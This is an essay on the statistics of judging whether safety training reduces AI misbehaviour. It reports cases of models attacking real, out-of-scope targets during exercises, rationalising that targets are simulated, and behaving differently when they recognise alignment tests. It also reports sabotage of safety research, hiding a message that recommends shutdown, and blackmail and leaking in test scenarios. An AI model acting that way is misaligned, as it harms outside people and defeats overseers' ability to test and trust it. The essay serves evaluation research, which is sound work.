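In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. Its experiments show what editing a model's reasoning can reveal. One internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic then started the model's reasoning with a sentence of its own:

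| Inserted sentence | Runs in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The environment is real | 100% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |

The neutral sentence is a control, like the rewording in the experiment on patients' gender. It raised the rate to 14% even though it didn't indicate whether the target was real, so the fair baseline for the other two sentences is 14%, not 5.5%.

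The September assessment also contains the most direct evidence about training, because Anthropic changed the training itself rather than only comparing releases. Adding more alignment environments (practice tasks with rewards for good conduct) to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. Anthropic thinks this may account for some of the improvement in its newest models. However, this result measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and a model might also reason more carefully because it has noticed a test.

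### The Institute's edits and scenarios

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute's own experiments. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 would have written just before submitting the malicious code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task, while another model simulated its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet.

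The additions did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 additions in place. But when asked separately, it needed only about four additions to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

An explicit section telling Mythos 5 not to attack did work, though not completely. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A record showing that the target was an established business hardly changed how often Opus 4.7 engaged with it (69% before, 67% after), but a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

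The Institute also built a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. For the Claude models, Järviniemi and colleagues report:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver the attack | Main stated reason when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
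| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs contained reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Such reasoning was much more common in the later models, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall in misbehavior to better alignment.

Low rates in this test can also come from limited skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but its stated reasons were mostly practical barriers, so it might attack more if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once, in 153 of its 200 runs, so the jump from 8% to 60% may partly reflect greater capability. Inability seems unlikely to explain the later Claude models' low rates, since their stated reasons were mainly scope or harm, although a stated reason isn't always the real one.

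Mythos 5 is also an unusual baseline. Anthropic calls it an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and both organisations studied it because it had caused an incident. A model chosen for study because it behaved badly will tend to look worse than its successors even if training hasn't improved, because some of its behaviour may come from an unlucky training run. Testing it again on new scenarios removes the effect of chance in the original 43 runs, but not the effect of chance during training.

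The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a separate incident, which had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. A rate of about 30% in this test and about 1% in another is a reason to be cautious about assuming that either would hold in real use.

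### What each experiment identifies

A graph of the problem needs these arrows:

- training → capability, recognition of the test, written reasoning and attacks
- capability → recognition and attacks
- realism of the test → recognition
- recognition → written reasoning and attacks

Training could lower the attack rate directly, which is the improvement Anthropic hopes for, or by making models more likely to recognize the test, which is what worries the Institute. The total effect of training includes both paths, so a lower attack rate is consistent with either.

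"Recognition" covers two beliefs with opposite effects. A model may attack more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it expects to harm nobody, but less if it thinks somebody is testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured the two beliefs separately. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, but still attacked in 32%. An analyst who combined both beliefs into one awareness score could find no effect on attacks even if each belief had a large one.

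The experiments estimate different things:

| What the researchers changed | What the result estimates |
| --- | --- |
| The model, across 100 scenarios | The effect of everything that differs between versions, in those tests |
| The information in Mythos 5's summary | The effect of that information on Mythos 5 at that moment |
| The first sentence of a model's reasoning | The effect of that sentence on that model |
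| The number of alignment environments in training | The effect of those environments on biased reasoning |

None of these experiments stops a newer model from recognising the alignment test and then counts its attacks. The dispute is about that count, which in mediation analysis is one of the two terms whose difference is the controlled direct effect.

Editing one model's reasoning comes close to answering this question, but a thought can have a large effect within a model and still explain very little of the change between versions. That change also depends on how often the thought appears unprompted in each version's reasoning. Suppose a sentence about harm to real people lowers a model's attack rate by 70 percentage points. If the thought appears in 20% of the older version's runs and 30% of the newer one's, it explains about 0.10 × 70 = 7 points of the difference, assuming it has the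 same effect in both.

### Setting aside the runs that mention a test

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test would select on something the training changed.

In an invented example, half the scenarios are very tempting and half are mildly tempting. When they don't recognise the test, the old and new versions of a model both attack in 90% of the very tempting scenarios and 30% of the mildly tempting ones. Neither attacks when it recognises the test. The old version never recognises it. The new version recognises it in 90% of the very tempting scenarios and 10% of the mildly tempting ones, perhaps because a very tempting target looks planted.

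The old version attacks in 60% of runs and the new one in 18%. By construction, recognizing the test explains the whole difference. After the analyst discards the runs in which the model recognized the test, nine in ten of the new version's remaining runs come from mildly tempting scenarios, and its attack rate across all the remaining runs is 36%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that better training lowered the attack rate from 60% to 36% when models don't notice the test.

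Comparing the versions scenario by scenario fixes this example. The Institute gave every model the same 100 scenarios, so it could do the same. But it ran the newest models only three times per scenario. If a model mentions the test in most runs, many scenarios will have no run without a mention to compare, which violates positivity. Runs of the same scenario also differ. If a model happens to examine its surroundings closely in one run, it may be more likely both to notice the test and to learn that the target is out of bounds. The closer look would then be a common cause of recognition and restraint, and the graph would need another point for it.

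### Stated awareness and real awareness

All of this assumes that the analyst knows when a model recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the Institute asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test.

The true figure could lie between the two or outside them. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the question may prompt the idea. If all 45% reflected recognition during the task, Mythos 5 must have both recognised the test and attacked in at least 5% of runs, because the 45% and the 60% of runs with an attack add up to 105%. So either the question prompted some of the answers, or recognising the test did not always stop Mythos 5 from attacking.

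Counting mentions of being tested is especially risky when comparing versions, because training also affects what a model writes. A newer version might mention tests more often than an older one without recognising them more often, or it might recognise them more often but mention them less.

A model's plans may also influence its written beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' reasoning about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Anthropic's internal research model interpreted 31% of the evidence it encountered during the task as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy shown the same evidence piece by piece interpreted 66% of it that way. The goal of finishing the task probably influenced the stated belief. If so, the graph needs an arrow from the plan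 to the written reasoning.

A model that has already decided against an attack might mention a possible test as one more reason not to attack. Attacks would then be rarer in runs that mention a test, even if recognizing the test had no effect on whether the model attacked.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said. It had found, for instance, that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Measurements of internal activity don't depend on what the model writes, but researchers need to check them against cases where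 they know what the model has recognised.

### How much recognition would explain the fall?

Even without a good measure of recognition, we can work out how common it would have to be to explain the whole difference. Mythos 5 tried to deliver the attack in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. Suppose the two models would have behaved identically if neither had recognised the test, and that recognition can only prevent attacks. Then Opus 5 must have recognised the test, and held back the attack as a result, in at least 59% of its runs.

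That minimum assumes that Opus 5 recognised the test only in runs where it would otherwise have attacked. If the runs where it recognised the test were otherwise like the rest, it would have attacked in 60% of the runs where it didn't, and it would have had to recognise the test in about 98% of all runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%.

Recognition therefore has to be very common to explain the whole fall, but less frequent recognition could still explain a large part of it. By the same calculation, if Opus 5 recognised the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the remaining 10% could be no higher than 10%. That would be strong evidence that training improved its behaviour if those runs were typical, but much weaker evidence if Opus 5 failed to recognise the test only where it had little incentive to attack.

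### A trial that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could fork a checkpoint from before the newer alignment training, train several copies with it and several without, and then test all of them both with and without recognition of the test. Suppose the attack rates came out like this:

| | Test not recognised | Test recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the new training | 60% | 10% |
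| With the new training | 20% | 2% |

Suppose also that models recognise the test in 5% of ordinary runs without the new training and 90% with it, and that recognition is unrelated to anything else that affects attacks. The attack rate in ordinary runs then falls by 53.7 points, from 57.5% without the training to 3.8% with it.

How much of that fall is due to recognition depends on which factor the analyst changes first, because the two interact. Changing the direct effect of training first attributes 38.4 points to training and 15.3 to recognition. Changing recognition first attributes 42.5 points to recognition and only 11.2 to training. Either change alone removes most of the attacks, so the second has few left to remove. Anthropic and the Institute could therefore both be right about the explanation each prefers.

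The left-hand column matters most to a developer deciding whether the training works, because ordinary use contains few tests to recognise. In that column, the training lowers attacks from 60% to 20%, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the fall from 57.5% to 3.8% suggests.

Preventing a model from noticing that it is in an alignment test is harder than telling it so, and the available methods are imperfect. One method is to start the model's reasoning with a sentence that treats the situation as ordinary work, with a neutral sentence as the control. Another is steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers find a pattern of activity that is stronger when the model recognises a test and subtract it, then repeat the experiment with a random pattern of the same size for comparison. If the first pattern also carries general caution about harm, subtracting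 it will increase attacks for a reason unrelated to tests, so it would help to check that the steered model still refuses plainly harmful requests.

Making the test more realistic avoids tampering with the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, a setting close to everyday use. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to take part, which left them no chance to sabotage the work. In a later round, UK AISI found almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It also gave models a sabotage attempt already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 never did, though the Institute urged caution because models increasingly recognise tests. Opus 4.7's zero may also reveal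 little about its behaviour in other settings. In Anthropic's September assessment, the same model attacked a real company in all four runs of one exercise.

A more realistic scenario may also change a model's behaviour by making a target more tempting or the potential harm more obvious. Researchers would therefore do best to vary small details that make a test recognisable, such as implausibly fast replies from a server, while keeping the task and stakes the same.

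Testing saved checkpoints could partly answer the question with less compute than retraining. Anthropic could run the scenarios on checkpoints from every stage of training and record when attacks fell and when recognition of the test rose. If attacks fell well before recognition rose, recognition could not have caused the early part of the fall. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it found that biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and took this as a sign that its training tasks don't directly reward it. If attacks and recognition changed at the same stage, the checkpoints couldn't show whether recognition caused the fall, and Anthropic would have to repeat that stage with and without the new alignment environments.

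## What can outsiders infer from released versions alone?

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't fork its checkpoints or read its training logs. They have perhaps a few dozen released models, many descended from the same base models, and developers rarely disclose what changed in training between versions. Outsiders can send prompts and study the answers, but they can't always be sure which model produced them.

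### Which model answered?

Software usually requests a model by name through an application programming interface (API). Many customers go through gateways, which resell access to several companies' models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) explains that the model that answers through a gateway may not be the one the customer requested, and cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches.

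Suppose a new version misbehaves in 5% of runs, but a gateway sends 30% of requests to a cheaper model that misbehaves in 20%. The measured rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, nearly twice the new version's true rate.

Researchers have developed ways to detect such substitutions. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint to compare a suspect service with an official API. In a test on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But it can't show whether the official API itself has changed, because that API is the reference. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how typical each answer is of the named model. The tester needs a local copy of that model, which rules out most closed models.

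A service can also change its filters, hidden instructions or settings without changing the weights. A safety result therefore applies to the service, settings and date of the test, and may not hold for the same model under other conditions. Alternating between tests of the old and new versions, on the same days and through the same service, at least prevents a temporary fault from affecting only one of them.

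### Safety scores and capability scores

Much of the outside research compares many models at once. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety benchmarks really measured general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's capability score was its position on the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differed most. This one number captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer:

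| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

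For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues argued that a developer could raise its ETHICS score just by training a larger model, then present the gain as safety progress. They called this "safetywashing" and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

The models in that study are now old, but the warning still applies. A correlation across models doesn't show that capability raised the safety scores, though. Companies with the largest computing budgets may also do the most safety training, which would make capability and safety scores rise together even if capability had no effect on safety.

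In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. They measured capability with a score combining two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA.

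More capable models tended to do better on simulated retail tasks (capability and success had a correlation of +0.60). They also tended to blackmail and leak more in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information (capability and safety had a correlation of −0.44). Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation with safety to −0.16, though the difference between −0.44 and −0.16 could be due to chance.

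Correlations across a small sample of models can be misleading. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with about 20 models, the study could easily have missed real correlations weaker than about 0.62.

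Scoring rules can also make safety results misleading. On R-Judge's main metric, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than the scores of five real models. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a less competent model can look safer.

### What a partial correlation can test

Wang and colleagues also calculated partial correlations, which measure whether two scores are still related after taking capability into account. They ranked the models on each score, predicted both ranks from the capability rank, and correlated the prediction errors. With S for the safety score, O for the other outcome and C for capability, the ordinary partial correlation is

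(r_SO − r_SC × r_OC) / √[(1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_OC²)]

where r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The partial correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, was +0.72. AgentHarm therefore contains information that the exam scores don't, although both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement is unsurprising.

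Adjusting safety scores for capability is a good way to find out whether a benchmark adds any information to a capability score. But it can't estimate the effect of safety training, because no variable in the calculation records the training. It can even hide that effect completely. Suppose every developer gives its models safety training in exact proportion to their capability, and safety scores depend only on that training. Once the analyst removes everything that capability predicts, only noise remains, even though training produced all the real differences in the models' scores.

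The capability score is also a post-treatment variable, so controlling for it in a regression can bias the estimated effect of the intervention. The score may also reflect things other than capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that capability factors extracted from benchmark scores appeared to be proxies for model size.

Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores differed in safety depending on who made them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and over half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Safety training is an obvious possible explanation, but so are the developers' data and filters, and the researchers say the comparison isn't causal.

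### Comparing before and after

Comparing successive versions from one developer removes the stable differences between companies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

To credit a change in behaviour between released versions to one part of the training, outsiders must assume that the behaviour would have stayed the same without that part. This is rarely plausible for a whole release.

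A longer series of releases allows a somewhat weaker assumption. If misbehaviour had been falling by 1 point per release and then fell by 7, the analyst could assume the old trend would have continued and attribute the other 6 points to whatever was new. This requires the same test on all the earlier versions, which may no longer be available. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models, notes that researchers can't measure withdrawn models through commercial services.

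### Subtracting the change in another behaviour

Economists often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. For a single developer, the "groups" can be two behaviours, only one of which the safety training targeted:

(targeted after − targeted before) − (untargeted after − untargeted before)

Suppose a developer announces new training against lying. Between releases, the rate of lying falls from 12% to 5%, and the rate of harassment, which the training didn't target, falls from 2% to 1%. Subtracting the change in harassment from the change in lying gives an estimated effect on lying of −7 − (−1) = −6 percentage points.

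This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the new training both rates would have changed by the same number of points. If the other changes in the release instead halved every kind of misbehaviour, lying would have fallen to 6% anyway, and the new training would account for only 1 point of the drop. Two releases aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, but earlier releases can help by showing whether the two rates used to change by the same number of points or by the same proportion.

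The method also assumes that the training had no effect on the untargeted behaviour, which is doubtful for language models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a dataset that teaches models to game evaluation metrics, and models trained on it also misbehave in other areas. Safety training may likewise affect behaviours it does not target. If training against lying also reduces harassment, subtracting the fall in harassment removes part of the training's benefit from the estimate.

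Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this design in *OpenGameEval* for a different question, whether newer models had seen the answers to a programming benchmark. The solutions to 38 tasks were public and those to 46 others were not. In each of four model families, they measured how the gap in scores between the two sets changed from an older model to a newer one. They assumed that greater capability would have raised both scores equally.

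The average change was −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0, so there was no consistent sign of contamination. But three of the families had gained only about 6 points on the whole benchmark, so an effect nearly as large as those gains is still within the interval. The design also can't detect contamination that the older and newer models share.

An outsider could instead compare two developers, only one of which introduced the training. Without the training, behaviour might have followed parallel trends only among models of similar capability, but the training may also have changed capability. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) covers this problem. If the training did change capability, controlling for it biases the estimate, but leaving it out means assuming that capability never affected the trend.

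They propose estimating what the variable would have been without the treatment and adjusting for that estimate. Under some conditions, adjusting for the pre-treatment value is enough. In their study of how losing a job affects earnings, the variable was a score for the worker's occupation, and their methods gave effects about 30% smaller than those found by either including the score or dropping it. But the approach needs untreated units that resemble the treated ones, and there may be no similar developer that did not use the intervention.

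### Negative controls

The harassment rate in the invented example serves as a negative-control outcome. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment must not affect such an outcome, and the outcome must be subject to the same sources of bias as the main comparison.

For language models, these conditions are hard to meet together. Harassment probably has many of the same causes as lying, but training against lying may well affect harassment too. The training is less likely to affect arithmetic slips, but those may share few causes with lying. Most safety training is also new, and *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* points out that choosing a negative control outcome is especially hard for new treatments, which may have many unknown effects.

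The safest use of a negative control is to detect bias. If models with a certain kind of safety training also make fewer arithmetic errors, their base models were probably better to begin with. Finding no difference is less informative, because two biases may have cancelled each other out, as *Negative controls* warns.

Correcting the bias requires stronger assumptions. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) explains that an analyst can subtract the apparent effect on the control outcome from the effect on the main one, which is difference-in-differences again. This works if the same unmeasured factors affect both outcomes by the same amount.

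Outsiders have one advantage over medical researchers, because they can easily measure dozens of behaviours. Bots and colleagues describe a method that uses many negative controls to estimate the typical size of the bias. Suppose 40 untargeted behaviours fell by 2 points on average between two releases, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and lying fell by 7. The fall in lying is 5 points larger than the average, or 1.7 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one untargeted behaviour in ten would be at least that far from the average in either direction. The fall in lying would then be weak evidence that the targeted training had a specific effect on lying, however many answers the researcher had collected. The 40 behaviours should start at rates similar to that of lying, since a behaviour with a rate of 1% can't fall by 7 points.

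### Using uneven improvement

When a company gives every user its new model at once, there is no comparison group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes a way to estimate, without such a group, whether a better model makes people use a product more. Tribbia, who works at Google, starts from the fact that models don't improve equally at everything, so users of the same version experience different quality.

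In his simulated data, one version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. A user who spends 90% of the time on coding and the rest on creative writing gets an average quality of 0.9 × 4.41 + 0.1 × 3.77 = 4.35. A user with the opposite mix gets 3.83. The method compares such users within each version, so launch publicity cancels out if it affects everyone equally. It uses each user's mix of tasks from the first seven weeks throughout, because people may move towards tasks the new model does well.

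The main assumption is that, among similar users of the same version, the mix of tasks is unrelated to anything else that affects engagement. This fails if programmers would have become more engaged anyway.

Tribbia simulated 100,000 users over 26 weeks and fitted his statistical model to a sample of 2,000 of them. His estimates of the effect were between 0.81 and 0.88, below the true value of 1.0, because past use is an imperfect measure of a user's real preferences. A correction for this raised the estimate to 1.017. But when he applied the same correction to session length, the estimate went from 0.396 to 0.459, further from the true value of 0.4.

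One check tested whether the next version's quality predicted current engagement, even though users hadn't seen that version yet. It did, but the result was uninformative because the simulated quality scores of successive versions were almost perfectly correlated. The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real users.

This method needs user logs, which outsiders don't have, and it estimates how a model affects its users, not how training affects the model. The same idea might still help with safety. If a developer published how many safety examples it had added on each of 20 topics, outsiders could check whether misbehaviour fell most on the topics with the most examples. Changes that affect every topic equally would cancel out in this comparison.

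The main danger is that developers add the most examples on the topics where a model tested worst. Scores on some of those topics would improve on a retest by chance alone, so outsiders should first retest the old version on new questions. Using Mythos 5 as a baseline has the same problem.

### What outsiders can randomise

Outsiders can't assign training at random, but they have full control over the test scenario. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Propensity Inference* to study what makes models act against people's intentions, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 simulated workplaces, independently randomized 12 of their features, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

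Six of the features were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model that pursues goals of its own. Examples are a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for. The other six included the date and the wording of instructions. For each model and workplace, the analysis fits

log odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where b is a baseline, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each c is the effect of one feature. Because chance alone set the features, nothing confounds these effects.

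In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The first two each had an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5. In 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect on a model in one of the workplaces, it increased misbehaviour. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't mainly acting on expected consequences. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of behaviour, and the strategic share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

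The overall rates of misbehaviour are less informative, because the first scenarios produced almost none and the researchers revised them until they produced more. Some models also wrote that they were being tested.

The experiment shows what each finished model responds to, but outsiders can't vary how the models were trained. In an invented example, an old version hides the message in 20% of runs when there is a conflict over goals and 10% when there isn't, while the new version hides it in 5% of runs either way. The new version may have stopped responding to the conflict because the developer trained it on similar conflicts or taught it obedience in general, or because it recognises the scenario as a test. Randomising more features would describe the change more exactly and might make some explanations less likely. It still couldn't show which part of the training was responsible, because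 all the training changes were made between the same two versions.

Outsiders can also change how a model runs. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Differences in training can't explain these increases, since both modes used the same weights.

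### What disclosure would add

Even a dated list of training changes would help, because outsiders using difference-in-differences need to know when an intervention began and which behaviours it targeted. The number of safety examples on each topic would let them make the comparison across topics.

Scores from before the intervention would be the next most useful, especially those staff saw when they decided to intervene. Outsiders usually can't recreate these scores, because developers withdraw old versions and seldom release the base model. A developer could publish them without revealing its weights or data.

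Outsiders could infer still more from checkpoints within one training process, as the open OLMo 3 models show. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and the finished Instruct model to 3.9%. Between the two, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose in the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others. Reinforcement learning only partly reversed the rise. Someone with only the base and Instruct models might wrongly assume that every stage of post-training had helped.

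Each training stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so comparing neighbouring checkpoints gives the effect of one whole stage on that model, apart from random variation between runs. The measured effect can depend heavily on the test. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that the preference stage of OLMo 3 raised the rate of harmful answers to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%. The researchers had picked those prompts because the model became vulnerable to them at that stage, so the increase doesn't apply to harmful requests in general.

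Checkpoints from partway through a training stage can show changes that the checkpoints at its start and end miss. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often models sought things like power or survival as a means to other goals. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this behaviour became more common early in reinforcement learning, then fell below the level measured just after supervised fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the study tested only the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and the final one. The rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between them, but we can't tell from this whether it rose first.

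Sibling checkpoints, which share a parent but receive different training, can isolate the effect of a single change if nothing else differs. The final Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 share a base model, and Think gave more unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench (7.6% against 3.9%). Latif and colleagues don't attribute the gap to reasoning alone, because the two versions also differ in training data and objectives.

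Outsiders can train more closely matched sibling models themselves when a developer publishes enough. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers restarted training from a published OLMo 2 checkpoint, including its optimiser state, and gave a treated model and a control the same post-training settings. A company that keeps its weights secret could instead give testers API access to a sibling trained without the safety intervention. That one model would isolate the intervention's effect better than a dozen additional ordinary releases, and a second pair trained with a different seed would give a first indication of how much of the difference was due to chance.
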